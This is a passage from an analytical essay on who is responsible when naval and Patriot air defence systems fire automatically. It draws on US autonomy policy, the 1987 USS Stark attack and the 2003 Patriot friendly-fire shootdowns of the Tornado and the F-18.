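The missile is the kind of target the captain had in mind when setting the criteria. The airliner is heading almost straight for the ship and has not answered the military query, but it is safe because its height and speed do not meet the criteria. A tired operator might have misread its height or speed.

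A friendly fighter is returning low and fast to stay below enemy radar, and it meets every condition in the captain's rule for automatic engagement. At 520 knots it would pass the ship in a little over a minute and a half, but Aegis can fire within seconds of matching it to the rule. The captain did not want to shoot down a friendly pilot, but approved a rule under which Aegis does so in these circumstances.

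The captain could have written a narrower rule. A ceiling of 200 feet would have spared the fighter and still covered this missile, but it could miss missiles that dive at their targets until the last moment. Montgomery's paper opens with a fictional attack of this kind, in which Chinese missiles descend on a US destroyer at three times the speed of sound. The captain could add a second statement for fast, diving objects, but the crew would then have another interaction between statements to understand. If the rule excluded the fighters' return route, an enemy might attack along it. If the rule covered only tracks already identified as hostile, it would not apply to the missile in the table until somebody changed the missile's label.

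The rule must also be consistent with orders from higher command. It allows firing at unknown tracks, which fits a "weapons free" order, but under a "weapons tight" order the captain would have to justify those shots as self-defence.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It was the first major update since 2012, according to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) by Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive. The 2023 directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. This includes systems that an operator supervises and can override, so Auto-Special and the automatic modes of Phalanx, C-RAM and Patriot fit the definition.

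The directive requires systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the system in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The system must complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or obtain more input from the operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

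Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

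Many air defence systems are exempt from the senior review. The exemption covers supervised systems that select and engage "materiel" targets for local defence against attacks too urgent or too numerous for normal handling. These systems may protect occupied installations or crewed ships and vehicles. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. The directive names no systems, but Phalanx and C-RAM seem to fit easily, as do Aegis and Patriot when they defend a ship or base against a missile raid. The directive has no separate provision for crewed or passenger aircraft, although Aegis and Patriot can also fire at them.

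Developers of exempt systems must still carry out the testing and legal review, and officials must document the reason for the exemption. The senior commander in a theatre may not use the systems outside the exempted purposes without specific approval. But the directive mostly covers how the department builds and approves weapons, and does not specify which officer on a ship or in a battery may turn on automatic fire.

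Supporters of deciding in advance can cite much in the directive. Work points out that it does not require a person to approve or even supervise every engagement, although some readers think it does. The American Mind argues that the directive accepts that the right amount of human control varies with the system and the mission, and recommends that the department express this through weapons control statuses.

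One of the directive's definitions is a problem for this view, however. It says that a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class of target. A doctrine statement describes a class, such as low, fast objects approaching from the north-west. In the directive's terms, then, the system selects the missile or fighter to engage, not the captain who activates Auto-Special. The directive allows this, but it does not support the claim that the captain chose each target in advance.

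The 2023 directive still governed the subject in mid-2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law. The article noted that "appropriate levels of human judgment" had never been clearly defined. The draft would make the phrase more concrete by requiring human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, and a fail-safe that allows manual control. It would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central collection of failures and near misses. Those records would make it easier to trace a bad shot to the rule that caused it and the officer who approved the rule.

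Definitions of autonomous weapons are also in dispute. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing ones rather than starting again. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that the president has told the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Aegis doctrine statements are a much older technology, but the question of what a commander has decided by approving a rule will also apply to newer systems.

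### When the rule meets a track nobody foresaw

The main objection to this view is that a captain who approves a class of targets cannot foresee everything that will fall into it. The fighter in the example may have been following a new return route that the crew had not heard about. In that case, the captain approved the rule for conditions that had since changed. The track may also be wrong. Montgomery notes that turbulent air and coastlines can make a radar show false objects or miss real ones, and a doctrine statement can only test what the radar and the crew have put into the computer.

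Work's own principles leave some room for this objection. He writes that a weapon may finish an attack on targets or groups "designated for attack by human operators", which is not quite what happens in Auto-Special. He also wants the person in charge to know enough to judge whether an attack on a specific target is lawful. A captain who has never seen the track can meet that standard only if practically anything matching the rule at that place and time will be a lawful target.

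The view that the commander decides in advance is sometimes realistic. CAPTOR, a Cold War mine, sat in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, there were no civilians at that depth, and allied submarines knew where the minefields were. The Pentagon developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could search about 62 square miles for missile launchers, but never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially if the search covered a larger area or lasted longer.

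Supporters of the view can therefore reply that a captain should write narrow rules, activate them briefly and keep a crew watching. Brief activation greatly reduces the risk to friendly and civilian aircraft. If 300 such flights pass near the ship each day and one in 10,000 matches the statement, leaving it active for a six-month deployment would produce about five matches. During a 20-minute activation, about four flights would pass, and the chance that one of them matches would be roughly one in 2,400.

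These invented figures assume that friendly aircraft always behave the same way. During an attack, more of them may return low, fast and damaged, without a working transponder. If one in 100 matches, the chance of a wrong match in the same 20 minutes rises to about 4 percent. A captain facing a dozen missiles might reasonably accept that risk, but should not use the peacetime figure to estimate it.

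The weakest part of the reply is its reliance on the supervising crew. Galluch would use Auto-Special when threats were coming in faster than his watch team could follow them. The same overloaded people would then have only seconds to notice that one of the matching tracks was a friend. They can hold the key and abort missiles, which may save an aircraft when only a few tracks are on the screen. But in a large raid, turning the key back to red to protect one fighter would also stop the ship from firing at the incoming missiles.

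Good supervision also depends on a crew that knows the system well. Filipoff, in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*, warns that frequent software updates make it harder for sailors to keep their skills current, and that scripted training can hide the decline in those skills. Even a crew that does check can be wrong, as the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg was when it shot down a US Navy fighter in 2024.

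The view convincingly explains who is responsible for the rule. A captain who sets the ceiling at 1,000 feet, knowing that friendly pilots may fly below it, has accepted a risk to those pilots and should answer for it. But accepting that risk is different from deciding to shoot down a particular aircraft, and nobody made that decision about the fighter. A captain's willingness to take the blame will not satisfy those who think a person must judge each target.

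A commander who activates the statement only briefly also needs some idea of when the attack will come. A ship near a hostile coast may face missiles at any hour for months. Its captain can leave the statement active and accept that wrong matches will accumulate, or keep it off and rely on the watch to recognise the first missile in time to activate the statement.

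## The view that a commander must have automatic defences ready

On this view, a ship's captain must answer for failing to fire at an incoming missile as well as for hitting friendly forces. Leaving automatic fire switched off is also a decision, and if a missile gets through, the people killed will be the captain's own crew.

Major Candace Valentine, a US Marine Corps lawyer, makes a version of this argument in the Marine Corps Gazette (2025). She writes about small units on islands that may lose contact with headquarters, and warns that "when commanders hesitate, Marines get hurt". She proposes that senior commanders approve powers in advance that take effect under set conditions, such as a loss of communications, using the Navy's pre-planned responses as a model. She discusses permission to use weapons, not automatic modes, but an automatic defence needs the same sort of preparation.

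Supporters can point to US rules that make self-defence a duty as well as a right, and to the 1987 attack on the frigate USS Stark, in which 37 sailors died without their ship firing a shot.

### Self-defence as a duty

The Standing Rules of Engagement apply to US forces in all military operations abroad and in the air and sea defence of the United States. The 2005 edition, CJCSI 3121.01B, was still current in January 2026, although Gary Corn, an Army lawyer who worked on a planned revision, described the revision as under way in 2016. The Department of Defense (2023) has released a copy with the classified parts removed.

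Under these rules, unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation to exercise unit self-defense". A unit can be a platoon, an aircraft or a ship, and its commander may also defend other US forces nearby. Defending foreign forces or foreign civilians normally requires authorisation from the President or the Secretary of Defense.

The right and the duty arise in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property that it has designated for protection. It includes force used to obstruct a US mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. An officer at any level may judge whether force is imminent, based on everything they know at the time. Under the rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. The specific signs of hostile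 intent are mostly classified, but Lin (2016), in *Drones and the Standing Rules of Engagement Regarding Self-Defense*, gives one example. If an anti-aircraft fire-control radar illuminates a US aircraft, the pilot may have the right to destroy the radar.

If time allows, the unit should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. Any force must be necessary, and its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what the defence requires. Before firing at an aircraft, a commander should also consider whether it might be a civil flight or a hijacked plane, or whether its pilot might be defecting, lost or in distress.

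A unit commander may limit how individual members of the unit defend themselves. Commanders at all levels may tighten rules that the Secretary of Defense has approved, provided they report it, but the unit commander keeps the right and duty to defend the unit. Corn (2016), in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, thinks the word "inherent" has misled many officers into believing that self-defence overrides any restraint from above. In his view, service members use force as agents of the state, which can regulate how they do it. His criticism is mostly about small units on land, and he accepts that it is reasonable to treat an attack on a warship as an attack on the nation.

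Self-defence requires a hostile act or hostile intent from the other side. Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, US units may attack it without waiting for either. In peacetime, or in a war their own country is not fighting, captains usually have only self-defence to rely on.

Automatic fire is easier to justify as self-defence against missiles than against aircraft. Phalanx checks a target's speed and path, and for a sea-skimming missile these checks come close to a test for a hostile act. They cannot establish hostile intent, because a friendly pilot in a damaged aircraft might fly the same path.

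The duty does not seem to require any particular mode. The rules let commanders use any lawful weapon or tactic that their superiors have not restricted. A captain does not break the rules merely by keeping Phalanx out of automatic mode, but needs some other way to stop a missile.

Trumbull (2012) writes in *The Basis of Unit Self-Defense and Implications for the Use of Force* that many other armed forces recognise unit self-defence, and that many countries' rules let troops use deadly force only when lesser means have failed or are not reasonably available. NATO also defines an imminent attack more narrowly than the United States does. Corn notes that NATO's rules use the words "manifest, instant, and overwhelming". An aircraft that turns towards a ship from 30 miles away might show hostile intent under the US rules before it met NATO's test, but a missile in flight towards the ship would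 meet both. The difference therefore matters more for firing at the aircraft than for switching on a gun that stops missiles.

### Phalanx and its settings

Phalanx carries its own radars. One searches for approaching objects, and another tracks the target and the gun's shells so the computer can correct the aim. In 1987 the gun fired 3,000 rounds a minute and could destroy a missile within about a mile of the ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile*.

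Its main settings were:

- Stand-by, from which the crew had to select another setting before the gun could engage.
- Anti-air warfare manual, in which the system searched for and tracked targets but a person had to order fire. Despite its name, this is a semi-automatic mode.
- Anti-air warfare automatic, the gun's automatic mode.

The Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, normally kept the gun in manual mode. He said in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* that in automatic mode it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile.

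The captain decided the normal setting. During a watch, the tactical action officer ran the combat centre and a fire control technician operated Phalanx. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's investigation of the attack, found that neither the tactical action officer nor the senior technician had brought Phalanx into manual, which implies that either could have done so. The Department of the Navy (2018) released his 1987 report with parts blacked out. The executive officer, the ship's second in command, had written authority to direct the tactical action officer in an emergency and to relieve him if necessary.

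The gun also needed power. A news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, quotes a Commander Urban as saying that Phalanx could fire within five seconds once the crew had "energised" it. But a ship at the Stark's level of alert, with a third of the crew on watch, would not typically have had its weapons energised.

### The attack of 17 May 1987

Iran and Iraq were at war. In nine months, Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 missions against shipping in the Persian Gulf and hit 40 ships, but never an American warship, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. Iraq was practically an ally. In February, US staff officers told the Stark's captain that a deliberate attack on a US ship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The orders for US ships in the Gulf included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

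The danger grew in the days before the attack, as Iraqi aircraft flew attack missions further south than usual on 13 and 14 May. Brindel attended an intelligence briefing about these missions on 16 May, and the Stark left Bahrain the next morning for a patrol station in international waters.

That evening, a US radar aircraft tracked an Iraqi Mirage fighter flying south. At about 20:15, Brindel told the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to watch it closely. At 20:50, the Phalanx operator went to the toilet without telling Moncrief. Five minutes later, Brindel asked why his own ship could not detect the Mirage, and an operator switched the radar to a different range setting. Brindel then went to his cabin, and nobody told him when the radar found the aircraft.

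The following times and distances come from the Department of the Navy. The times are approximate.

| Time | The Iraqi aircraft | The Stark's crew |
|---|---|---|
| 21:02 | Was on course to pass within 4 nautical miles | A radar operator reported this to Moncrief |
| 21:03 | Was 43 nautical miles away | The operator asked to radio a warning; Moncrief said "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | Turned towards the ship at 32.5 nautical miles | Nobody in the combat centre noticed |
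| 21:07 | Fired an Exocet missile | A lookout reported a bright light; Moncrief saw the turn and sent for the captain |
| 21:08 | Fired a second Exocet | Operators twice radioed the pilot to identify himself; a sailor went to arm the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | Was about 10 nautical miles away | A lookout reported an incoming missile; both missiles then hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

The officer Moncrief sent to the weapons console had to ask the executive officer, who was sitting there, to move. The executive officer had come in on routine business and had not asked about the tactical situation. The lookout's report of a missile reached the bridge and a sailor on the phones in the combat centre, but it did not reach Moncrief. According to a Pentagon account in the Los Angeles Times (1987), the crew locked a fire-control radar on to the Mirage only about five seconds before the first missile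 hit.

The first missile did not explode, but it spread burning fuel deep inside the ship. The second exploded just inside the hull. Thirty-seven sailors died. The rest of the crew kept the ship afloat and brought the fires under control with help from other ships.

Accounts of the Phalanx setting differ. Brindel first said that the crew was switching it from manual to automatic when the missile hit. Summers (1987) also wrote, in *Stark Tragedy*, that it was in a manual setting. The U.S. Naval Institute wrote that Moncrief placed it on stand-by only at 21:08. Sharp found that it was on stand-by for the whole attack. His finding deserves more weight because he held formal hearings and examined the ship's equipment.

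### What the investigators found and whom the Navy punished

Sharp's report described a general failure of readiness. Brindel thought the ship was at alert level "yellow", while the officers in the combat centre thought it was at the lower level, "white". The system that should have detected and tracked aircraft automatically was broken, and the crew had not formally reported the fault. The released copy omits the investigators' opinions, but the U.S. Naval Institute quotes some of them. The investigators judged that Brindel had "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership" and that the rules of engagement were sufficient for the Stark to warn the Mirage and defend itself without taking the first hit.

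The House Armed Services Committee's *Report on the staff investigation into the Iraqi attack* (1987) was more cautious. It found that no action by the Stark could have ruled out a hit, but that steps the crew did not take could have made one less likely. Time's *Those Who Cannot Remember the Past…* (2012) reprints that conclusion along with two criticisms from the committee's chairman, Les Aspin. He said the crew should have warned the pilot much sooner and turned the ship broadside so that it could use all its radars and weapons. The committee's staff had less evidence than Sharp because they interviewed only enlisted sailors.

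The Navy removed Brindel, Moncrief and the executive officer from their posts in June. A Navy review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief, and the Navy charged both with dereliction of duty. Admiral Frank Kelso, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet, gave them letters of reprimand instead. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, both accepted in writing that they were accountable for the ship's lack of readiness. Brindel retired at the lower rank of commander, which would cost him an estimated $100,000 in pension. Moncrief resigned after about eight years' service and got no pension. The Navy handled the executive officer's case separately because the allegations against him were less serious.

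Kelso said he was lenient because the attack was unexpected and came from a source the Navy had not considered likely to be hostile. He also credited both men with heroism in saving the ship, and did not want a long trial to add to the families' grief.

Brindel complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Brindel Quoted* that the investigation had not gone "high enough". He had a point, since his superiors had helped create the relaxed attitude towards Iraqi aircraft. But they had also warned him of an indiscriminate attack three months earlier and again that week.

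### Would automatic mode have stopped the missiles?

Supporters of this view need to show both that the crew failed to prepare and that automatic fire could have saved the ship. The evidence on the second point is mixed.

The Stark was heading north-west, and the missiles came from about 30 degrees to the left of its bow. The U.S. Naval Institute places that near the limit of the arc that the Phalanx gun could cover, so the missiles may have flown along the edge of its blind zone. Automatic mode would not have helped if the gun could not point at them. The crew could have corrected this by turning about 60 degrees to the right, to put the attack directly on the ship's left side. They had roughly four minutes after the Mirage turned towards them, which was probably enough, but the ship held its course.

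The gun had also failed one of its routine tests intermittently because a wire in the circuit that measures the barrel's elevation was badly connected. The crew had not fired it for training or calibration since 22 March, partly because they wrongly believed they could do so only in approved gunnery areas. Brindel knew of the fault, but his combat systems officer had told him Phalanx could still operate in an emergency setting. The U.S. Naval Institute found no evidence that the gun was out of action.

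Even a working Phalanx gun with a clear view might have missed, because an Exocet flying at about 600 miles an hour covers the last mile in six seconds. If Phalanx had a 70 percent chance of stopping each missile, a figure invented for illustration, and the two chances were independent, it would have stopped both about half the time and at least one 91 percent of the time. This fits the committee's conclusion that better defence would have reduced the danger without removing it. Phalanx can succeed in combat, as it did for the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea in 2024.

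Stopping one missile would have saved some lives, but it is hard to say how many. The U.S. Naval Institute attributes the casualties to the second missile. According to Sharp's report, the first did more damage because its fuel burned further inside the ship.

Moncrief could also have put Phalanx in manual mode. An alert operator might then have ordered fire in time, so the attack does not prove that the Stark needed automatic mode. However, the operator was away from his post and the lookout's warning never reached Moncrief, so the order might not have come. Phalanx could have fired without one in automatic mode. This is the strongest support that the Stark attack gives to the view, since crews will sometimes be absent or confused during an attack.

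Somebody still had to select automatic beforehand, and the people who should have done so had missed the Mirage's turn. Brindel could have left the gun in automatic throughout the patrol instead of relying on their alertness. Summers, a retired Army colonel, argued that this would have been derelict because friendly aircraft were common in the area. He also thought the crew had only about a minute to recognise the attack and change the setting, but that minute begins when the missile is already in the air. By then, Brindel had known about the Mirage for around an hour, and his crew had tracked it on their own radar for several minutes.

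Brindel could, for example, have given the watch a standing order to turn broadside, arm the decoys and switch Phalanx to automatic whenever an aircraft that might carry Exocets came within the missile's nominal range of 38 nautical miles. The Mirage came within that range between 21:03 and 21:05, so the watch would have had at least four minutes to act before the first hit. The order would have put few aircraft at risk, because Phalanx could reach only about a mile. Even the Mirage never came that close. The danger would have been to any friendly aircraft flying low and very near the ship during those minutes.

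Three days earlier, the crew of another US ship, the destroyer Coontz, had readied their defences without firing. When a Mirage came within 39 miles, they asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship broadside, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The Mirage never turned towards the ship.

### Whether punishment makes the next captain fire too soon

A navy that punishes captains for holding fire may encourage other captains to shoot at the wrong aircraft. The day after USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, Brindel said that the Stark incident had probably influenced the Vincennes captain's decision.

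Brindel also said he had learned the opposite lesson. According to Time, he recalled that a US warship had nearly shot down an Iranian Boeing 747 full of pilgrims, probably in 1985, and that senior officials then urged captains in the Gulf to show extreme restraint. He gave this as a reason for not firing at the Mirage. Brindel had an obvious interest in this explanation, and Navy officials could not immediately confirm the incident. But it is plausible that captains pay most attention to the latest mistake that ended a career. In October 1988, the Joint Chiefs of Staff revised the peacetime rules of engagement, mainly because, in Corn's account, the two crews had applied the self-defence provisions so inconsistently.

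Supporters can reply that the Navy punished Brindel and Moncrief for a lack of readiness, not for failing to shoot down an aircraft. Aspin criticised a late radio warning and a failure to turn the ship, and neither an earlier warning nor a turn would have harmed the Iraqi pilot. Early preparation can also make a mistaken shot less likely, because a crew that has already turned the ship and armed its decoys has less reason to fire at an aircraft whose intentions are unclear.

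In the Marine Corps Gazette, Valentine similarly argues that conditions written in advance add no risk of escalation beyond what the self-defence rules already allow, and may restrain a junior leader who is too eager to respond to apparent hostile intent. That seems right if the conditions are narrow and the leader still decides whether to fire. The argument is less convincing for automatic fire, where meeting the conditions can be enough to trigger a launch.

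The duty to be ready is therefore easy to defend when it applies to radio warnings, decoys and a change of course. There is also a good case for switching Phalanx to automatic for a few minutes when a missile attack looks possible, since the gun endangers only what comes very close to the ship. Patriot and Aegis can destroy aircraft many miles away, so a commander who kept them in automatic mode as a precaution would protect the crew by putting far more friendly pilots and airline passengers at risk.

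## The view that automatic fire should be rare and released from above

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units relied heavily on automatic operation while many friendly aircraft were flying, and in less than two weeks their missiles killed three allied airmen. The investigations that followed led to the view that crews should seldom use automatic mode, and that permission to fire should come from a headquarters with a wider picture of the airspace than a single battery has.

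Hawley argued that supervising a machine means noticing when it is wrong, and that a crew that has learned to trust it without question will rarely notice in time. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the secretary of defense, also called for more operator control. The US Air Force adopted the strictest form of central permission, but Hawley thought it unworkable against ballistic missiles. A person can therefore agree that automatic fire should be rare and still doubt that a distant headquarters should release each shot.

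### Where Patriot's automatic mode came from

When Hawley began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, its semi-automatic mode was a modest advance on older missile systems, but its automatic mode was a much bigger change. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once somebody authorised Safeguard to start, its computer ran the battle. That was reasonable in a nuclear war, when commanders would tolerate almost any mistake to stop a warhead. Patriot works lower down, where many kinds of aircraft fly and misidentification is more likely.

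Hawley calls Patriot's firing logic "brittle", meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous situations badly. Automatic mode also gave operators few ways to influence an engagement as it unfolded. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that units should not use the mode.

The Army changed its mind about automatic mode during the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for people to work through an engagement in semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic. The Army at first claimed to have intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it targeted. It later cut the claim to 24 warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, and the director of a congressional study said the best evidence supported four at most. The Army's confidence in automatic mode therefore rested on a much weaker record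 than it had believed. Reports also described near misses on friendly aircraft.

Hawley warned about these problems in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the people who designed the system and its training. Over the following years, the Army shortened the training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes a culture that emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

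### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003 (22 March in Britain), a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The missile struck at almost 18,000 feet and killed both men on board.

The battery's crew had been watching for ballistic missiles, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry. A symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's flight path met those criteria as it began its descent.

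The battery sent an encrypted IFF query, known as Mode 4, and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF set had probably lost power, which the cockpit display might not have shown. Coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a power failure might have stopped replies in both modes.

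The battery depended on a radio relay because its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board calls this autonomous operation, which does not mean that the battery fired by itself. The crew had no data link to show them what other radars detected. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that this left them with only Mode 4 to identify the aircraft.

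The crew fired without an order from above the battery, under rules that allowed self-defence against anti-radiation missiles. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, so the rules permitted the shot only because the Tornado had been mislabelled as one of these missiles. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

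The battery's mode is less certain. The British summary says the crew launched the missile and had about one minute to decide whether to engage. This fits semi-automatic mode, but a crew in automatic mode also has to decide whether to stop a launch. Hawley says the crew had less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, but neither source explains the difference. The British board thought that if the crew had held fire, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

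### The F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, in central Iraq. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the battery's radar but hurt nobody, AP reported. According to the Defense Science Board, he had mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, the battery's crew had left the system in automatic mode to take cover, and its radar had wrongly identified the F-16 as an enemy. If that is right, the crew could not have supervised the engagement properly. The battery did not fire, and there is no public account of anyone ordering it to. It is also unclear what state the battery's communications and the F-16's IFF were in, and exactly what type of target the computer had classified the aircraft as.

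### The F-18

UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, wrote in his last email home that avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his main concerns. More than 1,000 aircraft were flying over Iraq each day at the time. On 2 April, White was flying past Karbala on his way back to his aircraft carrier. Patriot batteries there were protecting the US Army's 3rd Infantry Division.

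The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the sequence of events that US Central Command, the headquarters for the war, later published. One battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front also reported a missile and judged that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone more confident. After the centre gave an order, two interceptors launched and White was killed.

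According to Hawley, commanders had told batteries after the loss of the Tornado to keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before the system fired. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, so the order to ready the launchers removed the only thing preventing a launch. Hawley thinks the battalion's tactical director, who wanted only to prepare, either did not know the batteries' mode or forgot it under pressure.

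Central Command's summary supports the part of this account in which a change in the launchers' status led directly to the shot. According to the summary, as quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a copy of a December 2004 news story, the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status and two Patriot interceptor missiles were launched". The staff had also broken the procedures for obtaining launch status. The Washington Post's paraphrase, that the centre ordered two missiles to be launched, omits the change in status.

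But the summary also says that the staff had to launch an interceptor quickly, which suggests that they meant to fire. The quoted passages do not mention automatic mode. Hawley was not at the command centre, but his team read the inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the system. The order to ready the launchers very probably released the shot, but it is less certain that this surprised the officer who gave the order.

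The two accounts also differ on what the radars detected. Central Command says the crews mistook White's jet for a missile. In Hawley's account, the interceptor flew towards a false track created by radar interference, searched for a target with its own seeker and found the F-18. If so, a correct IFF reply from White might not have saved him, because the track on the screen was not his aircraft. There is no public finding that his IFF failed.

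An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptors in flight. White's father said the interceptors reached the jet in less than ten seconds. Hawley thought the reprimand unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command said in 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### What the inquiries found

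Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that Patriot crews had no reason to shoot at aircraft, because no Iraqi aircraft were flying. He wanted much tighter rules of engagement. But the crews who killed the three airmen thought they were firing at missiles, so neither a stricter rule about aircraft nor a rule limiting automatic mode to missiles would have stopped them.

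The British board therefore closely examined how the computer labelled targets. It thought the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have, and that the rules of engagement did too little to protect mislabelled friendly aircraft. It also criticised the crew's training, which had not covered false alarms, and the planners, who had routed aircraft without considering where the Patriot batteries were. Most of these faults would have been dangerous whether or not the system was in automatic mode.

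The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft could not reliably share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board also thought Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, which the crews did not face in this war.

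The Army's own study began when Major General Michael Vane, the head of its air defence branch, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory traced the problem back to the system's designers, who had automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. Nobody had properly checked whether people could do that work. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army had neither fully corrected the fault nor taught crews about it.

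According to Hawley, good supervision is difficult even for a willing crew. Operators check the system less after it has worked correctly for hours. When something goes wrong, they step in late because they first have to work out what is happening. They also lose the skills they don't use, and simulators seldom reproduce the strange cases in which those skills matter most. According to a 2003 Army briefing obtained by Government Executive, Patriot officers' skills had similarly declined. They had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

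Hawley therefore rejects the idea that more automation lets an army use less skilled people. Operators must know the machine well enough to recognise a mistake it makes perhaps once in their career. The Army's board of inquiry thought Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training, and criticised the training for relying on "rote drills".

### What the 18 percent figure measures

Hawley and others often say that 18 percent of Patriot engagements in the 2003 war were friendly fire. US units carried out 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18 percent) that destroyed the Tornado and the F-18. The F-16 is not counted because the battery never fired at it.

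One incident more or less would change the figure greatly. Without the Tornado it would have been 10 percent (one in 10), and with a third aircraft 25 percent (three in 12). If the 11 engagements were a random sample of how Patriot performs in such conditions, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 2 and 52 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval).

The figure also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. Patriot crews did not engage another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. If US crews had engaged those six, the friendly-fire share would have fallen to two in 17, or 12 percent, but pilots would have been no safer.

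For a pilot, comparing the shootdowns with the number of flights is more useful. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one in every 20,000. That error rate is low, but the Defense Science Board noted that some 60 Patriot fire units watching that many flights had millions of chances to make a mistake. Yet there were few targets for fast, automatic fire, since Patriot engaged fewer than one enemy missile for every 4,000 friendly sorties.

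### What the Army changed

The Army adopted some of the proposals, mostly those involving equipment. The table compares the main recommendations with the changes that Hawley and the Ministry of Defence reported.

| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Operate Patriot manually and avoid automatic mode (Army briefing, 2003) | Adopted in part: some units kept launchers on standby, and the Army later added a setting that requires an operator's consent |
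| Give operators more control over firing (Defense Science Board and Army Research Laboratory) | Adopted in part: the Army added checks on firing decisions |
| Train crews to think through unfamiliar cases | Adopted in part: training now includes incidents like those of 2003, but is not much longer |
| Keep crews in their jobs long enough to become experts | Not adopted by 2017 |
| Check every aircraft's IFF after take-off and warn pilots of all IFF failures (Royal Air Force) | The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying this out |

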